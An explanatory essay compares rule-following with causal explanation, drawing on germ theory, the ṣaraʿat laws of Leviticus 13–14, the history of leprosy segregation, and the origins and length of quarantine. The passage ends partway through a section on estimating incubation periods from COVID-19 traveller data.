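# Explanations and procedures: what knowing the cause of disease adds to rules such as the quarantine of Leviticus

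## Rules, explanations and the germ theory of disease

A procedure, or rule, is an instruction for what to do in a given situation, without the reason it works. Recipes, purity laws and most first-aid advice are procedures. An explanation is an account of what produces an outcome and how, such as the theory that microbes cause infectious disease. People can often get the same result from either, which raises the question of what knowing the cause adds. Infectious disease is a good test case because people kept the sick away from the healthy for many centuries before anyone knew what passed between them.

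Suppose that a fever breaks out in a village and two people offer to deal with it. One of them knows a single rule: separate the sick for seven days. (The priests of Leviticus 13 worked with seven-day periods of this kind.) The other has no rule, but knows that something multiplies in the body of a sick person and passes to others by a particular route. On the first day they may well do the same thing. They part ways once somebody asks questions:

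- How long should the separation last? Seven days is the only answer the rule contains. Someone who knows the cause can see that the answer depends on how long a patient is able to pass the illness on.
- Which illnesses call for it? Some spread from person to person and some do not.
- What else would work? If the route is drinking water, boiling the water might do more than shutting people indoors.
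- When can the village stop? It can stop when nobody is left who could start the illness again.

Someone who knows the cause of a disease still has to find out how long patients stay infectious, and until then may have nothing better to offer than the seven days of Leviticus. But they know what to look for, and can recognise when separating patients is pointless, as it is with botulism. A bacterial toxin, usually in badly canned food, causes the disease, and patients do not pass it to their neighbours. *Principles of Epidemiology*, a training course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a cluster of cases in Taiwan. Isolating those patients would have protected nobody, because the source was one manufacturer's canned peanuts. Investigators traced the cases to the peanuts and had them recalled from warehouses, shops and homes.

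### Knowing that and knowing why

Aristotle drew a similar distinction in *Metaphysics* around 350 BC. Someone who remembers that a treatment helped Callias when he had a certain disease, and that it also helped Socrates and a number of others, has what Aristotle called experience. Someone who can judge that the treatment helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as bilious people with burning fevers, has art, in the old sense of a skilled craft based on principles. People with experience know that a thing is so, but people with art also know why, which Aristotle thought was the reason they could teach.

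Aristotle conflated general rules with explanations here. "This helps bilious people with fevers" is more general than a memory of Callias, but it is still a rule, which a student could memorize without knowing why it is true. An explanation would include what bile does in a fever and how the treatment changes that. Greek doctors did have such an account, the theory of bodily humours, but it was wrong. So a doctor could have a reason, teach it to others, and still be mistaken about Callias.

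Aristotle also conceded that experienced people do better in practice than people with theory but no experience. A doctor has to cure a particular patient, such as Callias, rather than mankind in general, and a theorist who cannot tell what kind of case Callias is will often fail.

Where a "why" should help is in extrapolation: using what one knows from some cases to predict or act in cases of a different kind. Memories of Callias and Socrates support a guess about the next grown man with the same fever. They are little help with a newborn, or with a fever nobody has seen before. A mechanism, meaning the chain of parts and steps by which a cause brings about its effect, gives the doctor something to work with, because she can go through the steps and ask which of them would still happen in the new patient. (Formal causal models are a mathematical version of this exercise.)

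Many true facts about a cause don't help with this. Benquo gives the example of yeast in *Zetetic explanation*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. Benquo's mother had learned at school how bread is made but still did not really know what yeast was. A pupil can learn the scientific name of yeast and the structure of its cell and still think of it as something that comes from a factory. Such lessons leave out the fact that yeast is "already on the flour", as Benquo added in the discussion below the essay.

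Seeds store energy, and microbes live on what leaks out where a grain cracks. Milling exposes far more of this food, and adding water lets the microbes use it and multiply. A cook without a packet of yeast can therefore mix flour and water, cover the bowl, and add a little more of both each day until the mixture bubbles. Saving part of a good batch for the next one also makes sense, because it gives the useful microbes a head start over any harmful ones.

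A reader called Said raised two objections. The first was that Benquo's recipe works just as well for someone who believes that flour and water turn into sourdough by magic. This is true of any good recipe, as long as the ingredients and the kitchen stay the same. The second, stronger objection was to Benquo's suggestion that readers could now make cider from nothing but fresh apples. Said replied that someone who reasoned from "wild yeast is everywhere" and left some apples lying about would get something terrible, and might be poisoned by mould. Traditional cider makers do rely on wild yeast, but they press the apples first and keep air away from the juice. The one-line explanation leaves out these steps, which determine which microbes dominate.

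The same discussion produced an example of a wrong explanation. Somebody had mashed potatoes with a drinking glass after a fork didn't work, and a reader supposed that the glass worked because it was heavier. But boiled potatoes are soft, as Said pointed out, so weight matters little. The glass works because it has a broad, flat base and the hand can press it straight down. Both explanations lead to the same predictions about ordinary kitchen utensils, but to different ones about a fork with a solid lead core or a glass made of light plastic. A false explanation like this can go unnoticed until someone extrapolates from it.

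### What germ theory claims

According to germ theory, microorganisms cause infectious diseases by multiplying in a host and passing to other hosts by specific routes. Epidemiologists describe these steps as a chain of infection. The table follows the version in the CDC course, but lists multiplication and symptoms as separate steps. It uses hepatitis A, a viral infection of the liver, as the example.

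| Step | What happens | Hepatitis A |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The microbe lives and grows in people, animals, soil or water | People, and rarely other primates |
| Way out | It leaves the host, usually from the part of the body where it has settled | Faeces |
| Route | It travels by touch, droplets, air, food, water, objects or insects | Unwashed hands, dirty water, uncooked food, raw shellfish |
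| Way in | It reaches tissue in which it can multiply | The mouth |
| Multiplication | It makes more of itself inside the host | About two to six weeks pass before symptoms |
| Symptoms | The host falls ill, or notices nothing | Fever and nausea, then jaundice; many infected children have no symptoms |
| Immunity | Antibodies protect the host against that microbe | Antibodies appear at about the time the illness does |

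An infection differs from a poisoning in that the microbe multiplies. The textbook *Medical Microbiology* (1996) defines infection as the replication of organisms in host tissue. A poison gets weaker as more people share it, but each new patient produces more of the microbe. In *Germs Cause Disease* (2012), the anthropologist Gregory Cochran credits germ theory with explaining why disease can spread so fast, why there are so many different diseases (each has its own microbe), and why catching one takes some kind of contact, even if indirect.

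A disease stops spreading if any one of the steps from source to multiplication fails. Immunity can also break the chain, because the microbe then has no susceptible host, but people who merely feel well can still infect others. The CDC course recommends aiming at whichever link is easiest to break. For hepatitis A, the table suggests clean water and washed hands. It also shows that separating the sick for seven days would start too late to prevent most of the spread, because the amount of virus in the faeces peaks in the week or two before symptoms begin and has fallen quickly by the time a patient turns yellow.

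The reasoning also applies to the Guinea worm, a parasite that is not a microbe. The female worm raises a painful blister on an infected person's skin. When the blister touches water, it opens and the worm releases larvae, which tiny water fleas eat. The larvae take 10 to 14 days to become infective inside the fleas. A person who then drinks the water develops a blister 10 to 14 months later. Someone who knows these steps would keep people with blisters out of ponds and strain the fleas from drinking water, rather than separate the infected for a week.

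In germ theory, a microbe can be necessary for a disease without being sufficient. Nobody develops tuberculosis without exposure to the tuberculosis bacterium, but many infected people never develop the disease. Nutrition, age and earlier immunity also affect who falls ill. People can prevent the disease without knowing these other factors, because removing one necessary factor is enough.

### How Pasteur and Koch established it

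Louis Pasteur, a French chemist, began studying germs through his work on fermentation. In the late 1850s he argued that living microbes turn sugar into alcohol and make milk go sour, with a different microbe for each process. Around 1860 he boiled broth in flasks whose long, bent necks were open to the air. Dust settled in the bend and the broth stayed clear. When he broke off the neck, or tipped the flask until the broth touched the dust, microbes soon clouded the broth. This showed that the microbes came from outside and were not generated by the broth itself.

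This left open whether microbes cause disease. Robert Koch, a German country doctor, investigated that question by studying anthrax, which kills sheep and cattle. In work he published in 1876, he put blood from animals that had died of anthrax into healthy mice. The mice died, and he found the same rod-shaped bacteria in their bodies. He then grew the bacteria outside any animal, in fluid from the eye of an ox, and the cultures killed mice too. He watched the rods form tough spores, which explained how a pasture could stay dangerous long after the sick animals had gone.

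Some other ingredient of the original blood could still have caused the deaths. Pasteur ruled this out in 1877 by dilution. He grew the bacteria in a flask, moved a drop to a fresh flask to grow again, and repeated this until practically nothing of the first drop of blood could remain. The last culture was as deadly as the first. Dilution would have made a poison harmless, so the cause had to be something that multiplies.

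Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 by similar methods, and Pasteur went on to make vaccines from weakened germs. The standard of proof became known as Koch's postulates: an investigator must find the microbe in every case of the disease and not in healthy people, grow it on its own, use it to produce the disease in a healthy animal, and recover it from that animal. The requirement about healthy people proved too strict, because Koch later found cholera bacteria in people who were well. Such carriers are now a standard part of the theory. They are also a serious practical problem, since people who do not know they are infected take no precautions.

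### Timing, spread and separation

The incubation period is the time from infection to first symptoms. It ranges from a few hours for some food poisoning to decades for AIDS and tuberculosis, according to *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases*. It depends partly on how fast the microbe replicates and how it entered the body. Doctors noticed the delay long before they could explain it. The Italian physician Girolamo Fracastoro described the incubation period of rabies in 1546.

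The infectious period is the time when an infected person can infect others. It can begin before symptoms appear and continue after they end. People with measles become infectious a few days before they feel ill, and chronic carriers of typhoid can remain infectious for months or years after they recover.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. If R stays at 2, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If R stays at one half, 1,000 cases lead to about one new case in that round. The value of R when nobody is immune and nothing is done to limit the spread is R0, which course notes from the University of California, San Francisco, call the basic reproductive number.

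A rough formula shows where R comes from:

R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

In an invented disease, a patient meets 10 people a day, infects each with a chance of 5 percent, and is infectious for 6 days. Each patient therefore infects an average of 10 × 0.05 × 6 = 3 others, so R is 3. If symptoms appear after 2 of those days and the patient goes straight into complete isolation, the patient can infect others for only 2 days and R falls to 1. If symptoms appear after 4 days, the same prompt isolation leaves R at 2, and new cases still double with each round of infection. Someone who knows only the rule "separate the sick" cannot tell these two diseases apart in advance.

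Immunity also lowers R. If two thirds of the people in the example were immune, R would drop from 3 to 1 without any isolation. This assumes that everyone mixes evenly, which they do not. The CDC course reports outbreaks of measles and rubella in populations where 85 to 90 percent were immune, and one reason it gives is that the people still at risk tend to live close together.

Even experts confuse the two forms of separation, isolation and quarantine. CDC's *About Quarantine and Isolation* defines isolation as separating people who are ill from people who are not. Quarantine separates people who seem well but may have been exposed, until it is clear whether they are infected. The length of an isolation should therefore depend on the infectious period, and the length of a quarantine mainly on the incubation period.

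People invented quarantine without germ theory. University of Chicago Magazine's *A world apart* recounts that officials in Dubrovnik issued the first formal order in 1377, making travellers from plague areas spend a month outside the city. People had learned by trial and error that this seemed to help. The article's account of Kaci Hickox shows what the theory can add. Hickox, a nurse, came home to the United States in 2014 after treating Ebola patients in West Africa, and the governor of New Jersey insisted on quarantine. But Ebola passes only from people who have symptoms, and Hickox had none, so she could watch for a fever at home and isolate herself if one came. CDC guidelines already recommended this for returning health workers. When Maine also ordered a quarantine, a judge found no evidence that it was medically necessary.

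In Dubrovnik a rule helped even without a theory to explain it, while in New Jersey officials applied a rule to a disease it did not fit. The claim to be tested is that causal knowledge lets people predict and act where no rule exists. If this is right, people who know how an illness spreads should do better than people who know only what to do, especially when the illness, the place or the available remedy is new. They may do no better when all three are familiar.

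## What Leviticus 13–14 prescribes and what it leaves out

Leviticus, the third book of the Hebrew Bible, consists mostly of laws about worship and purity. Chapters 13 and 14 deal with ṣaraʿat, a condition that can appear on skin, cloth, leather and the walls of houses. English Bibles traditionally translate the word as "leprosy". This is misleading, according to the notes in *Leviticus Chapter 13* from the US Catholic bishops' (USCCB) online Bible, because the Hebrew word covers several long-lasting skin diseases as well as fungus on fabrics and walls. The chapters give detailed instructions for recognising ṣaraʿat and dealing with affected people and things, but they include no treatment and almost nothing about its cause, apart from a remark that God may put it on a house.

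### How the priest decides

Anyone with a suspicious swelling, rash or discoloured patch has to see a priest. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the priest mainly checks whether the hair in the patch has turned white and whether the patch seems deeper than the skin. He then pronounces the person pure or impure ("clean" or "unclean" in older translations), or waits before deciding.

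| Inspection | What the priest sees | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| First | White hair, in a patch that looks deeper than the skin | Pronounces the person impure |
| First | A white swelling with white hair and raw flesh in it | Pronounces the person impure, with no waiting period |
| First | A white patch with no white hair and no apparent depth | Shuts the person up for seven days |
| After seven days | No spread and no change of colour | Shuts the person up for seven more days |
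| After the second week | A faded patch that has not spread | Pronounces the person pure once they have washed their clothes |
| Any later inspection | A patch that has spread | Pronounces the person impure |

The rules vary with the location of the patch. A patch on an old boil or burn requires only one week of waiting. On the scalp or in the beard, the priest looks for thin yellow hair, and before the second week the person shaves around the patch, presumably so that the priest can see whether it has grown. Ordinary baldness and dull white spots are pure.

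Later rabbis refined these inspections in the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE. Its tractate *Nego'im*, translated in the Soncino Babylonian Talmud, rules out inspections in the early morning, at noon and on cloudy days, because the light changes how white a patch looks. Rabbi Akiba suggested painting a ring of a medium shade around the patch, so that priests would judge very pale and very dark people by the same standard. But the priest did not have to understand any of this. If he was unlearned, a scholar could inspect the patch and tell him whether to say "unclean" or "clean".

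A person the priest has pronounced impure tears their clothes, leaves their hair dishevelled, covers their upper lip and calls out "Impure! Impure!" They live outside the camp as long as the condition lasts. If it heals, the priest goes out to check, and the purification in chapter 14 begins only after he has done so. In Sefaria's translation, the priest has one bird killed, dips a second bird in its blood, sprinkles the person seven times and lets the live bird go. The person washes, shaves and bathes, and may then enter the camp, but spends seven days outside their own tent and brings offerings on the eighth.

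The seven-day periods in chapter 13 are for diagnosis, though they are easy to mistake for a quarantine. They begin after a mark has appeared and, as the USCCB notes explain, give the priest time to tell a disease from something that is healing on its own. He does not shut up the patient's healthy family, who would be the people to watch if he were worried about exposure. Nothing in the chapter depends on an incubation period, and the isolation that follows a diagnosis has no fixed length, because it ends when the priest can see that the skin has healed.

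### How well the rules work as disease control

Some of this looks like a sensible response to an infectious disease. The priest isolates people with a visible illness, lets them back only once they are well, and burns cloth on which a stain keeps spreading. Other details are harder to explain that way.

The strangest rule is that the priest pronounces someone pure if their skin has turned white from head to foot (13:12–13). The person becomes impure if raw flesh appears, and pure again if that flesh turns white. A rabbinic ruling quoted in *The Tzaraʿat Paradox* (2021) allows this to happen "even a hundred times". If the aim were to stop an infection, someone with the condition all over would seem at least as dangerous as someone with a single patch.

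Two medical explanations would make the rule reasonable. The crust may have peeled off and left healed white skin, or the danger may lie in the raw flesh, so that someone with white skin and no sores is harmless. But elsewhere in the Bible, people who have just been struck with ṣaraʿat are "like snow", which is hard to reconcile with white skin as a sign of recovery. *The Tzaraʿat Paradox* turns instead to the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued that people find things polluting when they fall between categories. On this view, partly white skin is polluting because it is a mixture, and skin that is white all over is not.

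The rule for houses is a more serious problem for the disease-control reading. If the owner reports greenish or reddish streaks in a wall, the priest has the house emptied before he goes in to look, "so that nothing in the house may become impure" (14:36). Once he has closed up the house, anyone who enters is impure until evening. But a blanket that has lain against the wall for months stays pure if it is carried out before he inspects the house. An infection would have reached the blanket long before the priest arrived, and carrying it to a neighbour's house might spread it. The rule makes sense if impurity begins with the priest's decision. Rabbi Meir, in the Mishnah, took it as a kindness to the owner. He reasoned that wood, cloth and metal could be purified in a ritual bath but earthenware could not, so the rule saved the owner's cheap earthenware.

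Another problem is that ṣaraʿat can affect objects as well as people. Greenish or reddish stains on wool, linen or leather go through their own seven-day inspections, and so do the walls of houses. If washing does not change the colour of a stain on cloth, the owner burns the cloth, even if the stain has not spread. This might be good advice about mould, but mould on a wall and a rash on an arm share a name because they look alike, and they usually have nothing to do with each other.

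Appearance is also a poor guide to which skin diseases are contagious. The USCCB notes suggest that the flaky patch that spreads in a week or stays the same for two could be psoriasis, patchy eczema or a fungal infection, among others. Psoriasis and eczema are not contagious. The notes suggest that the yellow hair on the scalp could be a sign of either favus, a fungal infection, or kwashiorkor, a disease caused by lack of protein. A priest following Leviticus would send a child with either disease out of the camp. Someone who knew the causes would keep the child with favus from sharing combs and hats, and give the child with kwashiorkor more to eat.

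Rabbinic law moved further from anything a doctor would recommend. The Mishnah exempts a bridegroom from inspection during the seven days of his wedding feast, and everyone during a festival. Gentiles cannot contract this impurity, and neither can round houses, houses built on ships, or any house in Jerusalem. If a garment still under observation gets mixed up with others and nobody can identify it, all of them count as clean, because the rabbis treated doubtful impurity as no impurity. If the garment were a suspected source of infection, it would be safer to hold back all of them.

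The rabbis' reasons for postponing inspections were legal. The commentary in *Mishnayos Negaim Perek 3 Mishnah 2* takes "on the day" in 13:14 to imply that people should be examined on some days and left alone on others. In Sefaria's translation, a passage of the Talmud, the later rabbinic discussion of the Mishnah, adds that the delay spares people distress during the festival. OU Torah's *Siman*, a summary of the same discussion, also argues from the emptied house that if a priest may delay his inspection to save somebody's household goods, he may certainly delay it for a religious duty.

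That last argument extrapolates from a stated reason. The verse about the house is one of the few in these chapters that explains the purpose of an instruction, so the rabbis could apply that purpose to weddings and festivals. From the standpoint of infection, they reached the wrong conclusion, because a contagious guest can infect many people at a crowded feast.

The Mishnah is centuries later than Leviticus, so it cannot settle what the original priests thought. My Jewish Learning's *Moed Katan 7* reports that people treated ṣaraʿat as contagious in the biblical period, but that by the time of the rabbis it was a more spiritual affliction, which existed because a priest had declared it. The house rule suggests that the second idea was already present in Leviticus. The rabbis still required some separation. A person with ṣaraʿat could attend a synagogue only behind a partition ten handbreadths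 high, and had to arrive first and leave last.

### Ritual, danger or both

In Sefaria's translation of Numbers 5:2–3, the Israelites must send away anyone with an eruption, anyone with a genital discharge and anyone defiled by a corpse. The reason the Bible gives is that such people would defile the camp, where God lives. Scholars disagree about whether this was the original reason.

The Israeli scholar Yehezkel Kaufmann thought the lack of medicine was essential to these rules. He argued that purification in neighbouring religions was a battle against forces that could harm people and even gods, whereas in the Bible it comes after the danger has passed and plays no part in healing the sick. Jacob Milgrom, who wrote a three-volume commentary on Leviticus, developed this into a symbolic reading. He thought the symptoms fitted no known disease and the rituals represented the victory of life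 over death. His reading has some support, because the person sent outside the camp had to tear their clothes, let down their hair and cover their mouth, as Israelites also did in mourning.

Baruch Levine objected that Kaufmann's side had separated impurity from danger, which the Israelites did not do. He argued that the Bible classifies disease as impurity, and disease is dangerous, so impurity could be dangerous too. This is a fair point about the concept of impurity, but it does not show that people had to leave the camp because of the danger. Someone can classify a disease as impure, know that it is dangerous, and still exclude patients for the sake of the sanctuary.

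Yitzhaq Feder, a biblical scholar at the University of Haifa, combines the two positions. In *Behind the Scenes of a Priestly Polemic* (2015), he argues that impurity began partly as a folk theory of infection, and that the priestly writers later turned it into a concern about the sanctuary. They left out the danger of contagion, the idea of disease as punishment for sin, and every kind of cure.

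Several pieces of evidence suggest that people feared ṣaraʿat before it was linked to the sanctuary. In 2 Samuel, King David curses the family of his general Joab with ṣaraʿat, genital discharge, hunger and death by the sword. The first two would be odd additions to that list if they only kept people out of a temple. In 2 Kings, four men with ṣaraʿat live outside a city gate in a story that doesn't involve a sanctuary. The verses that do connect impurity with the sanctuary, including Numbers 5:2–3, belong to what many scholars consider the latest layers of the priestly text. Feder also rejects Milgrom's argument from the symptoms. Before laboratories, people grouped illnesses by how they looked, so one name could easily cover several real diseases.

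The table is based on the comparison in Feder (2017), *Tzaraat in Light of Its Mesopotamian Parallels*. Feder's main evidence is a 13th-century BCE clay tablet from Emar, a city on the Euphrates in what is now Syria. The tablet contains the only known ritual for treating *saḫaršubbû*, a Mesopotamian skin disease whose sufferers also had to leave their communities.

| | Emar tablet | Leviticus 13–14 |
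|---|---|---|
| Signs | White, yellow, red or black patches, and mixtures of these | Patches, mostly white or reddish white, with the colour of the hair, depth and spread |
| Cause | For yellow and red patches, "the hand of Sîn", the moon god | None for the skin disease |
| Treatment | Depends on the colour: a mixture with salt, barley and flour for white; human semen for seven days for yellow and red | None |
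| After recovery | The healer burns one partridge with a crab; the patient is wiped with another, which then goes free | The priest has one bird killed and sets another free |

Feder concludes that the priests who wrote Leviticus probably knew rituals of this kind and deliberately kept the beginning and end but cut the middle. Their motive would have been religious. If demons, curses and sins do not cause the disease, a healing ritual has nothing to drive out, and recovery depends on God alone. The story of Naaman in 2 Kings 5 has a similar message. Naaman, a foreign general with ṣaraʿat, recovers by washing in the Jordan and declares that there is no God except in Israel. The prophet Elisha's servant then gets the same disease through a curse for taking a gift from Naaman, not by touching him.

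The argument depends on what Leviticus leaves out, and there could be other reasons for the omissions. Isabel Cranz has suggested that priests left out demons because their job was to look after the sanctuary, while demons were a problem for individuals. Perhaps treatment was also someone else's job. Feder replies that chapter 14 is all about an individual who has been ill, so the sanctuary cannot be the whole explanation. The parallel with the two birds is also less secure than it looks in a table. The tablet's first editor, Akio Tsukimoto, translated the passage with a single partridge, whose blood may have purified the patient. Feder has good grammatical reasons for finding a second bird, but the resemblance partly depends on that reading. The difference in treatment does not depend on it, because the Emar tablet has remedies in either translation.

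Babylonian texts and Leviticus also both deal with mould on the walls of houses. In the Babylonian texts, the position of a fungus called *katarru* determined who would die. If it was on the outer north wall, the owner would die, and if it was on the east, his wife would. A priest scraped it off to prevent the death. The priest in Leviticus also removes the stain, but nobody in the house is in danger. The passage on houses seems to be a later addition to the chapter, which makes Babylonian influence more likely.

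In this report's terms, the Emar healer had an explanation and the Israelite priest had a procedure. The healer's explanation about the moon god was false, and rubbing semen on the rash is unlikely to have cured anyone. Israelite patients therefore probably lost little of medical value when the priests dropped both. They lacked an account of how the disease spread, although a rough one already existed.

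It appears in letters from Mari, another city on the Euphrates, from the 18th century BCE. In one, King Zimri-Lim tells his queen that a woman called Nanname is ill and has been mixing with many other women in the palace. He orders that nobody drink from her cup, sit on her seat or lie on her bed, because the disease is catching. *Coronavirus* (Feder, 2020) quotes another letter, whose writer wants people from towns that the disease has "touched" kept out of towns that it has not, so that they do not "touch the whole country".

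The people of Mari knew nothing about microbes, and as Feder points out they treated contagion as a supernatural danger that called for purification. But "it passes by touch" is already part of a mechanism. Someone who believes it can work out that cups, seats and beds all matter, and could add towels to the list without asking anybody. Nothing in Leviticus 13 would tell a priest whether a cup that a sick person had used was safe. (Chapter 15 does contain rules about beds and seats, but for people with genital discharges.)

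### Did Leviticus anticipate germ theory?

Some modern religious readers believe that these laws contain medical knowledge far ahead of their time. On this view, the priests isolated carriers, the cloth over the upper lip was a mask, and washing and burning were disinfection. Translations can encourage this idea. The one in StudyBible.info's *Leviticus 13:2-8* renders the Hebrew ṣaraʿat as "infectious skin disease", which makes contagion seem part of the original text. Even a scholarly introduction, Penn Libraries' *Between Disease and Symbol*, describes life outside the camp as quarantine and a necessary response to infectious disease.

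It is reasonable to make the modest claim that people may well have noticed that certain visible diseases spread, and that this experience may have shaped the rules. Feder notes that skin diseases and sexually transmitted diseases are among the most obvious examples of contagion, and Numbers 5 excludes people with either. But noticing contagion takes no advanced knowledge. The Mari letters are older than any likely date for Leviticus. Even chimpanzees avoid the sick. When polio broke out at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1960s, Jane Goodall saw healthy chimpanzees stare in fear at Pepe, a partly paralysed companion, and keep away from him.

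The details of Leviticus 13–14 count against the stronger claim that the writers knew, or had learned from God, how germs cause disease. The priest ignores the patient's family, and he has possibly contaminated goods carried out of a house so that they can stay pure. The cloth over the patient's lip was a gesture of mourning. The chapters exclude people with skin disease but have no comparable rule for people with fevers, coughs or diarrhoea, who would have been much better candidates for isolation.

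God may have given the Israelites only the instructions and withheld the explanation, as a defender could say. But then Leviticus does not contain germ theory, and its readers could not use it as one. Over some two thousand years of close study, they worked out from these chapters that a round house cannot have ṣaraʿat, but they did not work out that people should boil dirty water.

### From ṣaraʿat to Hansen's disease

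The rule came without a reason, so its later users had to decide whom it applied to by the name of the disease, and the meaning of that name changed. According to the notes in Bible Study Reader's *Leviticus 13*, the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, uses *lepra* for ṣaraʿat, and this became "leprosy" in English. Greek doctors used *lepra* for scaly skin complaints and called what is now known as leprosy, or Hansen's disease, *elephantiasis*. But when medieval scholars translated Arabic medical books into Latin, they used *lepra* for that disease too. A Christian whose neighbour had damaged nerves and a disfigured face could then look up the word in the Bible and read that the neighbour should live outside the camp.

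It is uncertain whether ṣaraʿat ever included Hansen's disease. According to the USCCB notes, it probably did not, while Feder thinks Hansen's disease was at least one of the conditions people meant by ṣaraʿat and *saḫaršubbû*. The inspections seven days apart suggest that it was not the typical case. Its patches usually change over months or years, so a priest who looked again after one or two weeks would rarely have seen a difference.

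By the late Middle Ages, doctors had often taken over the priest's role. Feder quotes a certificate from 1411 in which three masters of the Paris medical faculty report examining Jean de Bierville, whom certain people suspected of having *lepra*. They found no true sign of it and declared that nobody should fear his company "on account of contagious disease". The procedure was much the same as in Leviticus, with an accusation, an inspection and a verdict, but the doctors now had contagion as a reason for excluding people.

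They were right that the disease is contagious. In 1873 the Norwegian doctor Gerhard Armauer Hansen found rod-shaped bacteria in tissue from patients, when many of his colleagues thought leprosy was hereditary. He could not complete the proof that Koch would soon supply for anthrax and tuberculosis, because no one could grow the bacteria in the laboratory, and no one has since. Infecting people on purpose was also difficult. Hansen's older colleague Daniel Danielssen had injected himself with material from patients and stayed well. In 1879 Hansen pricked a patient's eye, without her consent, with material from someone who had another form of the disease, and he lost his hospital post over it.

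These failures were a clue to how the disease behaves. About 95 percent of people are naturally resistant to the bacterium. The rest usually catch it only after months of close contact with an untreated patient, and their symptoms take about five years on average to appear, sometimes twenty. The disease survives because an untreated patient can stay infectious for years, so even a tiny chance of infection per contact, multiplied by that many days, can bring R above 1. Because the chance per contact is so small, shaking hands with a patient or living in the same town carries almost no risk. The patient's family, however, has usually been exposed for years before the diagnosis.

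A British commission that studied leprosy in India in 1890 and 1891 concluded that the risk of contagion was very small and advised against compulsory segregation. But in 1897 the first international leprosy conference, in Berlin, accepted that Hansen's bacterium caused the disease, declared it contagious and incurable, and recommended isolation on the Norwegian model. A Norwegian law of 1885 required patients to live in separate rooms at home or go to hospital. Cases in Norway had been falling for decades, which seemed to confirm that isolation worked. But housing and food had improved over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the law.

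In 1897, germ theory made the old rule look scientific but did not correct it. Knowing that a microbe causes a disease does not tell anyone how easily it spreads. Without that knowledge, the delegates relied on caution and on a fear of "lepers" that owed a good deal to the Bible. Governments often went much further than Norway had. Hawaii had begun sending patients to a remote peninsula on the island of Molokai in 1866, before anyone had seen the bacterium, and about 8,000 people eventually lived there. Japan passed its first segregation law in 1907 and extended it to every patient in 1931.

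Effective treatment undermined these policies. In the 1940s doctors in Louisiana showed that sulfone drugs could control the disease, and later combinations of drugs cured it and made patients non-infectious soon after they began treatment. In 1958 an international congress in Tokyo called for an end to compulsory segregation. Hawaii ended it in 1969. Japan kept its segregation law until 1996, and in 2001 a court in Kumamoto ruled that the government should have abandoned the policy decades earlier.

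## How long to separate people: working it out from the timing of infection

Dubrovnik was the independent republic of Ragusa when its council ordered the month-long quarantine of 1377. According to *Dubrovnik’s Invention of the Quarantine and the Transfer of Knowledge* (Ravančić, 2021), any Ragusan who visited the isolated travellers had to stay with them for thirty days, and so did anyone who took them food without the council's permission. The council meant this as a penalty, but it was also a sensible precaution, because a visitor could have caught the plague.

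Other cities had been harsher. In 1348 the archbishop of Milan ordered the first three plague houses boarded up with the sick, the well and the dead inside. In 1374 Milan drove its plague patients out of the city. Ragusa depended on trade between East and West, and according to *The Old Port of Dubrovnik* (2002), suspending that trade would have been disastrous. A waiting period still let merchants in eventually.

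Ravančić thinks the order shows that officials with no medical theory of contagion understood the incubation period remarkably well. They did understand that someone who looked well could still be bringing plague, but nothing suggests that they knew how long the disease took to appear. The city had no major outbreak until 1391, but fourteen years in one city is only weak evidence that the order worked.

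### Why forty days, and why it worked

Venice issued similar orders in 1403 and opened a permanent quarantine hospital, or lazaretto, on an island in 1423. It also lengthened the wait to forty days. The word "quarantine" comes from *quaranta*, Italian for forty.

Nobody knows why the Venetians chose forty days. Tognotti (2013), in *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*, and Snopes' *Does ‘Quarantine’ Originate from the Word ‘Forty’ (Days) in Italian?* give several theories. Lent lasts forty days, as did Jesus' fast in the wilderness. The number four had a special meaning for followers of Pythagoras. People may have believed that foul air took forty days to leave bodies and cargo. The Greek doctrine of "critical days" also held that a contagious disease would develop within forty days of exposure, which is in effect an incubation period, though far too long for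 plague.

Another possibility is that thirty days had proved too short, though this is unlikely for the travellers themselves. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Plague* (2026) gives an incubation period of one to seven days. CDC (2026) gives two to eight days for bubonic plague, which people usually get from flea bites, and one to six for pneumonic plague, which patients spread by coughing. If ships did bring plague ashore after thirty days, it more likely came from the cargo. Tognotti notes that forty days was long enough for infected fleas to die.

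Any wait of more than about eight days would therefore have caught nearly all the travellers who were incubating plague, and a city could choose a long enough wait by luck. It was much harder to discover that a wait was too long. If a merchant fell ill a week after his release, people would hear about it, but if he was held a month longer than necessary and stayed well, nothing showed that he could have been released sooner.

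Some of the extra time was useful. People in a lazaretto lived close together, and a passenger who fell ill on the eighth day could have infected the man in the next bed, whose own eight days would start then. Forty days is long enough for five such rounds. A modern hospital would restart the count for the people the patient had exposed and let the others go.

The rest of the time was wasted. If a crew of twenty waited forty days when eight would have been enough, they lost 640 days of work between them. The burden was also uneven. University of Chicago Magazine reports that by the 19th century, wealthy passengers at Malta moved into the lazaretto while the crew stayed in cramped quarters on board. According to Tognotti, opponents of quarantine in that century complained that it damaged commerce and gave people a false sense of security.

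The Venetians could have shortened the wait without knowing about bacteria. If the clerks had written down the day each person in the lazaretto fell ill, a few years of records would probably have shown that most cases of plague came early in the stay. The idea that a person catches the disease at a particular moment and falls ill after a delay is only a small part of germ theory, but it is enough to let people measure how long a quarantine needs to be.

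### Calculating the wait

Let F(t) be the share of infected people who have symptoms by day t after exposure, counting only those who will develop symptoms at some point. A quarantine of t days misses a share of 1 − F(t): the people who feel well when they leave and fall ill later. If N people each have a chance p of having caught the disease, the expected number of missed cases is

N × p × (1 − F(t))

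F is difficult to estimate because most patients don't know when they caught the disease. Lauer, Grantz and colleagues (2020), in *The Incubation Period of COVID-19 From Publicly Reported Confirmed Cases*, got round this by studying travellers. They collected reports of 181 people with COVID-19 outside Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began. Of these, 161 had recently visited or lived in Hubei's capital, Wuhan. A visitor who was in Wuhan from 10 to 12 January and fell ill on the 17th, for example, must have had an incubation period of about five to seven days. With enough such intervals, a statistician can estimate the whole curve.

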